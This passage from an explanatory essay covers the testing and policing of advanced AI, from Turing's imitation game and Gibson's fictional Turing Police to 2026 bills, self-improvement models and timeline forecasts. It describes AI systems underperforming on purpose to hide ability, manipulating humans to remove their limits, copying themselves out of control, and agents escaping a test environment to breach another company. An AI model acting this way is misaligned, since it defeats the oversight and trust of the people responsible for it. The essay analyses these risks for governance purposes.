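# Testing and policing advanced AI before it gains lasting power: from the fictional Turing Police to real regulators

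## The idea of policing machine intelligence, from Turing to Neuromancer

Policing machine intelligence means setting up a way to recognise a dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) and an institution with the power to stop it before the system, or the people who control it, gain power that nobody can take back. The vocabulary of the subject comes largely from two writers. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) described a test for machine intelligence in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, and in a 1951 radio talk he said that machines might one day take control. The novelist William Gibson (1984) gave Turing's name to a fictional treaty body in *Neuromancer*. Its Turing Registry keeps a list of AIs and limits their intelligence, and its Turing Police arrest people who help them grow. The institution remained fiction until 2026, when governments, legislators and AI companies began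 to propose real versions of it and build parts of them.

### The imitation game

Turing opened his paper with the question "Can machines think?" but soon replaced it with a game. Answering the question would require definitions of "machine" and "think". If those came from ordinary usage, he argued, the answer would have to come from something like a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd. Later in the paper he called the original question too meaningless to deserve discussion.

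Three people play the first version: a man, a woman and an interrogator. The interrogator sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and must decide which of them is the woman. He questions them in writing, ideally over a teleprinter, so that he can't judge by their voices. The man tries to make him answer wrongly and may lie, while the woman tries to help him. Turing thought her best strategy was probably to answer truthfully, but noted that insisting she is the real woman wouldn't help, since the man can write the same. Then a machine takes the man's part. Turing replaces the question "Can machines think?" with whether the interrogator now decides wrongly as often as he did when a man and a woman played.

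Later in the paper, Turing restated the game with a digital computer in the part of A and a man in the part of B. The Turing test, as people now use the name, is a simplified form in which a judge exchanges text with a machine and a human and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. This is a modest bar, because a machine would meet it by misleading three interrogators in ten, and an interrogator who tossed a coin would be wrong half the time. Modern language models have passed versions of the game.

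A later commentary with the same title, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence (1950)*, quotes Turing's friend Robin Gandy, a mathematical logician, who called Turing's paper propaganda meant to persuade philosophers and scientists to take seriously the fact that computers could behave intelligently. Turing did not design the game to detect danger, and its rules make it poorly suited to that purpose. A player may boast of strength or heroism, but the interrogator may not demand a practical demonstration. Turing also conceded that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and still lose because it differs so much from a human. He considered this objection very strong, but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does play well. That is enough to show that machine intelligence is possible, because a single success proves it. But an inspector needs to be confident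 that a machine that fails the test is harmless, and the imitation game gives no grounds for that confidence.

In one of the sample exchanges in Turing's paper, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The player pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105621, but the correct sum is 105721. Turing does not comment on the error there, but he later explains that a machine programmed for the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because its accuracy would otherwise give it away. A low score can therefore come from a system that could have done better, which is a lasting problem for anyone testing machines for dangerous abilities.

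Turing also wanted his definition of a machine to cover devices whose builders used largely experimental methods and cannot satisfactorily describe how the devices work. An examiner can judge such a device by little except its behaviour. He wrote that in the near future a computer might help to make up its own programmes, predict the effect of changes to its own structure, and modify its programmes after observing the results of its own behaviour. Researchers now use the term recursive self-improvement for the most advanced form of this, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same.

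Turing's "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" discusses the fear of thinking machines only briefly. He called one objection "Heads in the Sand": the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so we should hope they cannot. He thought this objection too insubstantial to need refuting and recommended consolation instead.

### Turing's remarks on machines taking control

He returned to this fear in two BBC radio talks of about 1951. One of them, "Can Digital Computers Think?", was the third of five talks by British computer pioneers. It was broadcast on 15 May 1951 on the Third Programme, the BBC's service for serious music, literature and speech. Jones (2004) reports in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* that the BBC's transcript survives but no sound recording does. Turing's own script also survives, and the Turing Archive's catalogue entry, *Can digital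 computers think?*, lists it as eight sheets of annotated typescript.

Much of the talk defends the view that it is reasonable to call digital computers potential brains. Turing then asked where humans would stand if a machine thought more intelligently than they do. People might keep the machines in a subservient position, he said, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but even then they would feel greatly humbled as a species. He mentioned the power switch only as a concession; his subject was the humiliation, and he compared the prospect to the pig or the rat overtaking mankind. He called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote" and thought that, if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic* treats the remark about the switch as a joke with a good measure of common sense.

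He went further in the other talk, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory". According to the commentary *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory (c.1951)*, he gave it on *The '51 Society*, a BBC discussion programme from Manchester in which a panel debated a guest's talk. Turing assumed for the sake of argument that intelligent machines were possible and considered the consequences. He said that once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded, "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control," and referred his listeners to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

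Historians disagree about how serious Turing was. Some think he was gently mocking people who panic about machines, while others think he was satirising intellectuals who feared for their position. He proposed no register, inspector or law. The only safeguard he mentioned was a switch, and he did not say who should control it. The talk did not start a debate about safety. Jones could find only one review, by Martin Armstrong in the BBC weekly *The Listener*. Armstrong complained that talk of thinking machines misused the word "think" and added that the idea did not frighten him.

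### The Turing Registry and the Turing Police

Gibson's *Neuromancer* added a law governing machine intelligence and officers to enforce it. In the novel, rich corporations own AIs, and hackers break into corporate computers through a shared virtual space. The hacker Case and the hired fighter Molly work for a man named Armitage without knowing who is behind him. Molly pays to find out and gets only a name, Wintermute. The Finn, a dealer in stolen software, takes about ten minutes to trace it to an AI in Berne with Turing Registry numbers and limited Swiss citizenship. A family corporation, Tessier-Ashpool, owns the AI's mainframe and original software.

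Registration thus ties an AI to a place and an owner. The rules also deny AIs any autonomy, so Case at first assumes that the company must be giving Armitage his orders. "Hard-wired shackles" keep the machine from getting smarter. *NEUROMANCER by William Gibson* (Shepherd, 2011) quotes an exchange in which Case explains that some AIs are hardly brighter than dogs, while the best are "as smart as the Turing heat is willing to let 'em get". "Heat" is old gangster slang for the police. *William Gibson* (Brians, 2016), a university study guide to the novel, describes the Turing heat as officers whose job is to keep computers from "improper levels of intelligence and power".

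The shackled AIs can also be destroyed, as Case learns from the Dixie Flatline, a recording of a dead hacker's mind that advises him. The Flatline tells him that an AI can work hard and buy itself time to write cookbooks, but Turing will wipe it the nanosecond it starts to work out how to make itself smarter. "Every AI ever built has an electro-magnetic shotgun wired to its forehead," he says. Alan Turing had anticipated the forbidden act in 1950, when he wrote that computers might alter their own programmes.

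The officers appear in the middle of the book, when three Turing agents arrest Case on Freeside, an orbital resort, and charge him with conspiring to augment an artificial intelligence. They tell him that the treaties they operate under give them a good deal of flexibility. Their law applies to human accomplices, whom the shackles and the shotgun cannot affect.

No character in Neuromancer explains how the Turing Registry measures intelligence, who sets the permitted level, or how anyone would notice that an AI had begun to improve itself. The Turing Police are named after the inventor of the imitation game, but the game plays no part in their work.

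### How Gibson's institution fails

Wintermute eventually gets free, and the safeguards fail at different points. It cannot remove its own shackles, so it hires people who can, working through Armitage, a personality it built in the damaged mind of a former soldier named Corto. A built-in limit of this kind works only if no human will remove it, and Wintermute has the money and the skill in manipulation to find people who will.

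The register is accurate but does not help. The Flatline cannot see how anyone would tell a move by the parent company from one the AI makes on its own. Case has the same problem when he traces the attack program sent to him. A Frankfurt firm shipped it, a Berne firm owns the Frankfurt firm, and three more steps of ownership lead to Tessier-Ashpool. A company in Tessier-Ashpool's own group has therefore supplied the program for breaking into Tessier-Ashpool's AI, and outsiders have no way of finding out why. No share in Tessier-Ashpool has changed hands on the open market for over a hundred years, and family members take turns in frozen sleep, so it is hard to tell which generation is running the firm. An authority that has only names and registration numbers, and no right to examine the owner's affairs, cannot establish who gives the orders.

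The limit also has a gap, because it applies to registered machines one at a time and the dangerous step is combining them. The Berne machine is linked to another Tessier-Ashpool AI in Rio de Janeiro, and the break-in is meant to let the two merge. Each can stay within its permitted intelligence as long as they remain apart.

The Turing agents find and arrest Case before the break-in, but they do so on Freeside, a station that Tessier-Ashpool owns almost entirely. They have legal authority there but no equipment they can trust, and Wintermute kills all three by turning the station's own machines on them. The shotgun never fires, because a device of that sort depends on somebody noticing the forbidden act in time. In the novel, hired humans carry out the act for the AI in a single raid on the Tessier-Ashpool family's private quarters, using a password that a family member speaks.

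The deepest weakness of the Turing Police is that they guard against an AI escaping from its owner, when in *Neuromancer* an owner planned the escape. Marie-France Tessier, one of the firm's founders, had commissioned the AIs and built into Wintermute the compulsion to unite with its counterpart. She imagined a symbiosis in which the machines would make the company's decisions for the family.

After the merger, Case asks the new mind whether it is running the world now, and it answers that things are no different. Gibson never shows it doing large-scale harm, but he ends with a change that the responsible authority can no longer undo. A plot is not evidence of how often real safeguards fail, since the novelist arranges the failures. Still, the failures in this novel are specific enough to check a real design against.

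### Three other fictional designs

In Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), the novel Turing referred his listeners to, a professor has convinced his country that machines are developing so much faster than animals or plants ever did that they will eventually supplant mankind. The Erewhonians have destroyed every machine that had been in use for 271 years or less and forbidden further inventions. When the narrator arrives with a watch in his pocket, he gets into trouble with a magistrate.

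The method's one real advantage is that it needs no test. An inspector only has to know how old a type of machine is. But age is a poor guide to danger. In Butler's account, the parties argued for years over whether to save the mangle, a laundry press that many washerwomen used, and the limit of 271 years just excluded it. Butler also describes a civil war between machinists and anti-machinists that reportedly halved the population, and an opposing argument that machines are extra limbs of the human body.

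Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965) goes further than a cut-off date and bans thinking machines altogether. Long before the story begins, a crusade called the Butlerian Jihad has left behind a religious commandment not to make a machine in the likeness of a human mind. There is no permitted level to measure or argue about, and because the rule is a matter of faith, ordinary people enforce it on one another. Even so, the ban had exceptions. The novel's appendices mention the planets Ix and Richese, which escaped the worst of the Jihad and kept an advanced machine culture. The ban also left power concentrated among some of the human specialists who took over the computers' work. The navigators of the Spacing Guild, for example, have a monopoly on travel between the stars that lets them bargain with emperors.

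In Ridley Scott's film *Blade Runner* (1982), special police officers hunt down and kill replicants, artificial humans who are manufactured by a corporation and illegal on Earth. To identify one, an officer asks emotionally loaded questions while an instrument, the Voight-Kampff machine, registers involuntary reactions such as changes in the pupil. As in Turing's game, a judge asks questions to tell an artificial being from a human, but this test also examines the body, which Turing had deliberately hidden from view.

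The test identifies older models in twenty or thirty questions. Rachael, a newer replicant to whom the manufacturer has given false memories, takes more than a hundred, and she believes that she is human. Each time the manufacturer improves its product, the examiners' method has to catch up. Testing is also dangerous for the examiners. In an early scene, a replicant who realises that he is about to fail shoots the man testing him. In Philip K. Dick's novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968), the source of the film, the police also worry that humans with certain mental illnesses would fail the test and be killed by mistake. Even a perfect result would establish only what the subject is, not whether it is a threat, as Rachael fails although she has threatened nobody.

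### Two dangers and the tasks of a regime

Butler's law is based on a machine's age and Herbert's on its likeness to a human mind, while Scott's policemen go by a being's origin. Current proposals focus mainly on what a system can do and how it behaves, and they use their own terms. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model can leave the frontier without changing, once other developers have built better ones. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or what it tends to do, which can differ. In Turing's example of the wrong sum, the machine can add correctly but tends not to when playing the game.

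Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts outside its operators' authority and they cannot readily stop it. A system that oversteps its instructions and stops when an operator cuts the power has malfunctioned, perhaps seriously, but its operators have not lost control of it. Consolidation of power means gaining control over people, resources or institutions in a way that others can no longer reverse. Either an AI or people using one might do this.

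Fiction about rebellious machines tends to blur these two cases. When an AI seizes power, people lose control of it first, and the warning signs are in its behavior, such as concealing abilities, recruiting help, or trying to change its own limits. When people seize power with an AI, they may never lose control of it. The system may obey every instruction and pass every test of obedience, so the warning signs are in who can give it instructions and what they ask it to do. One of Herbert's characters describes this second case, recalling that men had handed their thinking over to machines in the hope of freedom, but this "only permitted other men with machines to enslave them".

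The two cases need different remedies. An off switch held by the owner is a sensible precaution against a disobedient system, but it offers no protection against the owner. Stricter obedience may even make matters worse if the wrong person gives the orders. The two cases can also occur together, as in *Neuromancer*, where a founder's plan and a machine's compulsion lead toward the same outcome and the investigators cannot separate them. An authority that has prepared for only one case may misinterpret what it finds.

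Whatever danger it addresses, a regime of this kind has to find the systems, test them, decide what to allow based on the results, and enforce that decision. To find them, it must learn which systems exist, where they run, who owns them and who can command them. A registration number provides at best part of this information, and with real registries, developers may not register their systems. The regime must also detect when developers alter or combine systems after registration.

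Examiners have to choose what to test for and find ways to bring out abilities that a system does not show by default. They have to update their tests as developers build new systems, or they will end up like the officers with the Voight-Kampff machine, using a method that fits the previous generation. They also have to know how often a test misses a danger and how often it raises a false alarm, because the two errors harm different people.

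Testing a system is separate from deciding what to do about the result. Someone must decide in advance which results call for a closer look and which for a ban, and must have the authority to apply those rules when the owner objects. The usual method is a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which a model becomes subject to further duties. A threshold that is too low covers harmless machines, and one that is too high takes effect only after the system or its owner is beyond control.

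Finally, enforcement has to work on the machines themselves. An authority can order a developer to stop training a model, or it can act against one already in use, as the US government did when it issued an order against a released model in 2026. In both cases, it needs a way to check that the developer has complied, staff and equipment that neither the system nor its owner can turn against the authority, and some control over copies in other countries.

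## Whether to build the checks before they are needed

In *Neuromancer* the Turing Police exist long before Wintermute plans its escape. A real government has to decide whether to pay for such a body while the danger is still a forecast. The argument for paying early has four premises:

1. A seizure of power by an AI, or by people using one, could be irreversible.
2. Clear warning of it may come late.
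3. Institutions able to prevent it take longer to build than the warning allows.
4. People who design a check now can aim it well enough for it to work later.

A government can safely wait for a clear warning only if it can then build a working authority before the point of no return. If there is enough time, waiting does little harm, and the authority knows more when it starts. If building the authority would take longer than that, a government that waits will finish too late. Even then, an early start is wasted if the authority watches for the wrong thing.

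### Whether a seizure of power could be permanent

Dictatorships usually end because rulers depend on soldiers, officials and workers who can refuse orders, and because every ruler dies. Advanced AI might weaken both limits. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a leader whose AI systems do the work of soldiers and officials no longer needs those people to cooperate. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that AI systems could pursue a fixed set of goals long after the people who chose them have died, since computers can copy and store information almost without error. An AI acting on its own might also copy itself to computers outside its developer's control, where the copies could keep running after the original was switched off.

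This reasoning is about systems that nobody has built, and in 2026 humans could still reverse what happened. In June the US government forced Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to suspend its most advanced ones for nearly three weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. In July, OpenAI agents (AI programs that work without constant human supervision) escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another technology company. The breach was serious, but it gave neither the agents nor OpenAI lasting power over anyone.

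American politicians disagree about whether the danger is real. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". It also reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar plan to introduce a bill that would permanently ban "superintelligence". A summary of the bill defines the term partly by whether a system is capable enough to dominate humans, for example by overthrowing the US government.

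Irreversibility is a reason to give different weights to acting too early and acting too late, because a legislature can repeal a bad rule but cannot undo a successful seizure of power. It does not settle by itself whether to build the checks early. If a permanent loss counted as infinitely bad, even a tiny chance of it would justify any precaution, however harmful. Early rules also do some permanent damage. Companies that profit from a rule will defend it, and when a rule delays a medicine by five years, some people die waiting. An authority able to stop any model is also a concentration of power. Irreversibility therefore favours early measures that are easy to undo.

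### Good's intelligence explosion

The best-known reason to expect little warning comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion" and that human intelligence would fall far behind.

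If he was right, most of the change comes at the end, and anyone who projects last year's pace forward will greatly overestimate how much time is left.

Recursive self-improvement is supposed to drive the explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, complain that people use the term inconsistently. Some apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which could cover almost every technology in history, while others reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. The economists prefer to ask about *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power. They use "intelligence explosion" only for the extreme case in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

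Their basic model tracks algorithmic efficiency, A, which rises as developers need less computation to reach a given level of ability. By one measure, the training time needed to match the language model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The level of A affects how fast it improves, both because past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder to find and because better algorithms produce more capable models, which help with research.

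The model expresses each effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by one per cent. The elasticities along the path from algorithms to capable models and back to research multiply together, and the direct effect of past discoveries is added to the product. Acceleration sustains itself when

(effect of A on new discoveries) + (effect of A on capabilities) × (effect of capabilities on new discoveries) > 1.

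If this total, E, stays constant and outside inputs stay fixed, the growth rate of A is proportional to A raised to the power E − 1. With E at 0.5, each fourfold gain in efficiency halves the growth rate, which falls toward zero. With E at 1.5, the same gain doubles the growth rate. With E at exactly 1, growth is exponential at a constant rate.

By this analysis, Good was too confident when he wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could do the designing. Even if machines did all the research, progress could still slow down if the difficulty of finding good ideas rose fast enough. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the direct effect of past discoveries is well below 1, and steady progress has required more and more researchers.

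Bottlenecks can also end an acceleration after it has begun. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts the cost of that one to zero, the total falls only by half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such uneven help to cause "growth spurts". They also distinguish narrow abilities, which are useful for improving algorithms, from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Narrow abilities might accelerate without the broad ones.

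### What the 2026 evidence says about warning

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close the loop is to sustaining itself, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. The economists used engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work to estimate that the gain has been about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared. They call this a back-of-the-envelope figure and say that the gain per point has been rising recently, so they do not rule out reaching 15 per cent in the near future.

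The companies' own reports give mixed evidence. In June 2026 OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* claimed early signs of recursive self-improvement in existing systems, by which the company meant that AI was speeding up AI development. In September Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision, which rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. But Anthropic also said it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

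These two findings are compatible. If the index measured shares of working time, and Claude finished its 26 per cent instantly, the remaining 74 per cent would still take as long as before. Research would go about 1.35 times as fast, and the pace would double only once AI did half the work. The index is weak as an independent measure, because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. But when the share rises this much in six months, there is little time between a low reading and a high one.

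A steady pace is also no proof of safety. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the process with a reproduction number, similar to the one epidemiologists use for infections, that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of models. A developer can cross that line before any acceleration is visible, just as an epidemic can start to grow while there are few cases. Fast progress is not a reliable alarm either, because it can happen with the number below 1, for instance when companies spend more on computing. The paper suggests monitoring the feedback itself, including how fully improvements carry over into the next model and how long a development cycle lasts. Outsiders can do this only if companies share the data.

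Warnings of other dangers did arrive in 2026, and politicians reacted to them. In April, Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had groundbreaking hacking abilities. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation, reports that Representative Lori Trahan gave this as her reason for negotiating a bipartisan bill on frontier models. After the Hugging Face breach, members of both parties proposed more bills. But hacking has victims who complain, while research inside a company can speed up without anyone outside noticing. People who use an AI to gain power would also have good reason to keep quiet. The evidence supports the premise that warning *may* come late, but does not show that it will.

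### What can change in eighteen months

The time needed to build institutions is easier to study, because legislators write start dates into their bills. In November 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act (SAFE AI Act). Jacobs's office describes it as a set of federal safety requirements for frontier models (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A discussion draft followed. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider the bill the strongest of three serious ones but say its biggest problem is time. The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most other duties would start only after 18 months.

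The *time horizon*, a measure developed by the research organisation METR, gives a rough idea of how far models could advance in that time. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50 per cent chance of success. A horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

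Estimates of how quickly the horizon doubles depend on the years they cover. METR put the doubling time at about seven months for 2019 to 2025, but in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) it found 89 days for the period since 2024. In May 2026, UK AISI calculated 4.2 months for a stricter horizon that requires success 80 per cent of the time, and in June Anthropic gave a figure of roughly four months.

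If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t months. The table shows the horizon after 18 months, starting from 16 hours, which was METR's lower bound for an early version of Mythos in spring 2026.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 18 months | Growth | A 16-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.6 | about 6-fold | about 95 hours, or over two working weeks |
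| 4 months | 4.5 | about 23-fold | about 360 hours, or nine working weeks |
| 89 days | 6.2 | about 71-fold | about 1,140 hours, or 29 working weeks |

If the trend held, regulators who planned their tests around the models that existed when the bill became law would begin enforcing the rules on models that can complete tasks six times as long, even on the slowest estimate.

These figures are extrapolations, and small errors in the growth rate compound. After a year and a half, a four-month doubling time gives a result almost four times as high as a seven-month one. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. With a four-month doubling time, a 20 per cent reduction delays any given level by only about six weeks. METR also considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring horizons above 16 hours, and every figure in the last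 column exceeds that.

The trend would steepen if AI did more to speed up AI research. It could flatten if electricity or capital ran short, because past progress in algorithms has depended on growing supplies of computing power. A time horizon also doesn't measure danger, and a model that can complete tasks 23 times as long is not therefore 23 times as likely to seize power.

### How quickly governments can act

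Governments can act faster than the 18 months suggest. The June suspension of Anthropic's models needed no new AI law. *Transformer*, the newsletter Hashim and colleagues write for, reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act, the bill that came out of Trahan's negotiations, went from discussion draft to formal introduction in seven weeks, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

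Passing a bill is harder than introducing one. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation, and the House was about to leave until after the November elections. The Democrats then won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Ending a filibuster takes 60 senators, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted to override a Trump veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republican representatives to join them.

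States face fewer obstacles but also write long delays into their laws. New York's law on frontier models takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *United States*, a survey of the new requirements by the lawyer Tam. In California, an ordinary law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who wants the state to move sooner, describes two faster routes. An urgency measure takes effect the day the governor signs it but needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. A law passed in a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends.

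The shortage of qualified people is harder to overcome. Wiblin says there are too few independent evaluators to audit every laboratory in depth. *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says that no private market for such checks exists yet and that one will probably take time to develop, so it would have the government do the checking at first. A company can sign a contract with an auditor before the end of the year, but setting that deadline does not increase the number of qualified auditors. The SAFE AI Act would likewise give officials the power to halt a model well before the start of the routine testing that could show them when to use it.

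This premise is the best supported of the four if it is read as a claim about expertise. Governments can issue orders quickly, but nobody has shown that they can quickly assemble staff who know which orders to issue.

### Aiming at a danger that nobody has seen

The strongest reason for waiting is that an early rule may address the wrong problem. The British scholar David Collingridge described this difficulty, known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change its course but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have formed around it, and change has become slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early British royal commission on the motor car, which considered dust from untarred roads the most serious problem.

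Each side in the argument over early action can cite half of Collingridge's dilemma. Collingridge distrusted forecasts, so he recommended making decisions that are easy to correct and monitoring to catch mistakes early, rather than picking a side. A permanent technical definition of dangerous AI would fail that standard, but an authority that can revise its own tests might meet it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, offer a fuller case against early restriction in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society about as much as electricity or the internet did, and about as gradually. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and the adoption of those products by firms and institutions. Adoption takes decades, because organisations have to change how they work and people are rightly cautious in fields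 where errors can kill. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them. If AI gains influence this slowly, W is long, and society can correct mistakes as it goes.

They also oppose restricting who may build advanced AI, even if the future is uncertain. They argue that such limits are hard to enforce and concentrate the technology in a few companies, where one failure can affect everyone. They prefer resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. Governments can build resilience by strengthening defences against cyberattacks, collecting incident reports and protecting whistleblowers, which are useful measures whichever forecast turns out right.

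Events since Narayanan and Kapoor's essay have weakened their argument from slow adoption. The rise in Anthropic's index suggests that a developer can use its own model for research without waiting for customers to reorganise. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came out of a test environment, so the harm did not depend on the public adopting a product. But Cunningham and colleagues' distinction between narrow and broad abilities gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support, because AI research could accelerate inside a few companies without producing systems able to run an economy or an army.

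Resilience is also limited, by definition, to harm from which people can recover. It is therefore a good defense against most cyberattacks but a poor one against a seizure of power, although strong computer security would make such a seizure harder. The disagreement thus depends on how likely an irreversible loss is, which no experiment has measured.

### Keeping options open

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of LawAI have tried to find a policy that does not depend on settling this disagreement. Their essay *Radical Optionality* recommends that governments avoid overregulation in the short term while rapidly building the institutions, sources of information and legal powers they would need in a wide range of situations. Winter and Bullock assume there is a real possibility that AI will transform society within ten years at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and that it is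 deeply uncertain what such systems will be able to do and how to govern them. They also assume that a technology so important to national security will inevitably need some government oversight, and that building the capacity for that oversight takes years, which means that B is long. They do not try to prove the ten-year assumption and write for readers who already think such a transformation possible.

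Their proposal postpones part of the problem of aim, because an official can learn how models work and receive reports of incidents before knowing which ability will prove dangerous. Mackenzie Arnold, also of LawAI, proposed a concrete version after the summer's breaches. He called for mandatory incident reporting with powers to investigate, more insight into how companies use models internally, and a government able to respond, all before the next major incident.

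A legal power to intervene helps only if officials use it. If self-improvement crosses its threshold without visible acceleration, they may see no reason to act. Critics can also reply that officials tend to use legal powers once they have them, so a policy of keeping options open may lead to the restriction it was meant to postpone.

A separate LawAI proposal is meant to remove some of this discretion. Legislators would pass a rule now that takes effect only when AI can do most of the compliance work. In the proposal's example, a law against exporting certain risky models would start one month after the Commerce Secretary finds that an automated system can recognise them. The system's false positive and false negative rates could each be no higher than 1 per cent, and each check could cost no more than $10,000. This would delay regulation for people who fear it while giving people who want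 it a firmer commitment than a promise.

The proposal concedes that its sample text does not require the Secretary to make the finding. It also assumes that models too weak to automate compliance are probably less dangerous, at least where danger rises with general ability. That assumption could fail if progress is uneven, since a model might become very good at hacking before it can reliably classify other models.

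### Fast and slow forecasts

How long a government can wait depends on when dangerous systems arrive, and forecasts made in 2026 differ by decades. Wiblin's is one of the earliest. He says full recursive self-improvement might become possible in the summer of 2027, after which progress could run 2 to 20 times as fast as now. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May that the chance of an AI building its successor without human involvement was about 30 per cent by 2027 and 60 per cent by the end of 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he feared that a group of AI agents could take control of "the entire internet" within 6 to 12 months.

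In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and forecasters with strong track records and got much later dates. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If it does arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for forecasters.

Part of the gap exists because the forecasts are about different events. The institute asked about AI that outperforms nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, whereas Clark and Wiblin discussed only AI research. AI research could be automated decades earlier without contradicting the experts. There are also reasons to doubt both groups. The people with the shortest forecasts mostly work at AI companies or campaign about AI risk, and the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert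 substantially underestimates progress.

Early preparation can still be useful if the slow forecasts are right. An authority that opened in 2028 would have about two decades to improve its tests before 2050, though it would need a budget and companies would have to do the paperwork. The case for restrictions depends far more on which forecast is right, because each year of a ban or a strict limit deprives people of whatever they would have gained from the technology.

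The fastest forecasts are a bigger problem for the plan to build institutions. If Trump had signed the SAFE AI Act on 4 December 2026, most of its duties would have begun in June 2028, three months after OpenAI's target date and a year after Wiblin's. Wiblin concludes that measures to slow self-improvement must be in place within three to nine months. On that schedule, a government has to rely on emergency orders, its existing powers and what companies agree to do. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security. Amodei has also suggested that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days before developers use powerful new models to build their successors. He rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, while Casar thinks only a ban on uncontrollable AI would be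 enough.

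## Choosing what to test for

Examiners need to know what they are looking for, and Gibson's novel gives them no guidance. The five main candidates are likeness to a human, general intelligence, specific dangerous capabilities, harmful tendencies and consciousness.

A good test target distinguishes dangerous systems from harmless ones early enough for people to act. Two competent testers who examine the same system separately should also reach the same verdict. Otherwise, a developer who dislikes one verdict will look for a tester who gives another.

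| Target | Does it track the danger? | How early does it warn? | Would two testers agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human likeness | Weakly. It shows that a system can pass for a person in conversation | Unreliably. Models passed in 2025, but a specialised hacking system might never pass | Fairly well under fixed rules, though the prompt and the choice of judges change the result |
| General intelligence | Partly. Broad ability makes many dangers likelier, but an average hides which ones | Early as a rising score, late as a yes-or-no verdict | Yes on a fixed set of tests, no on whether a system "is" generally intelligent |
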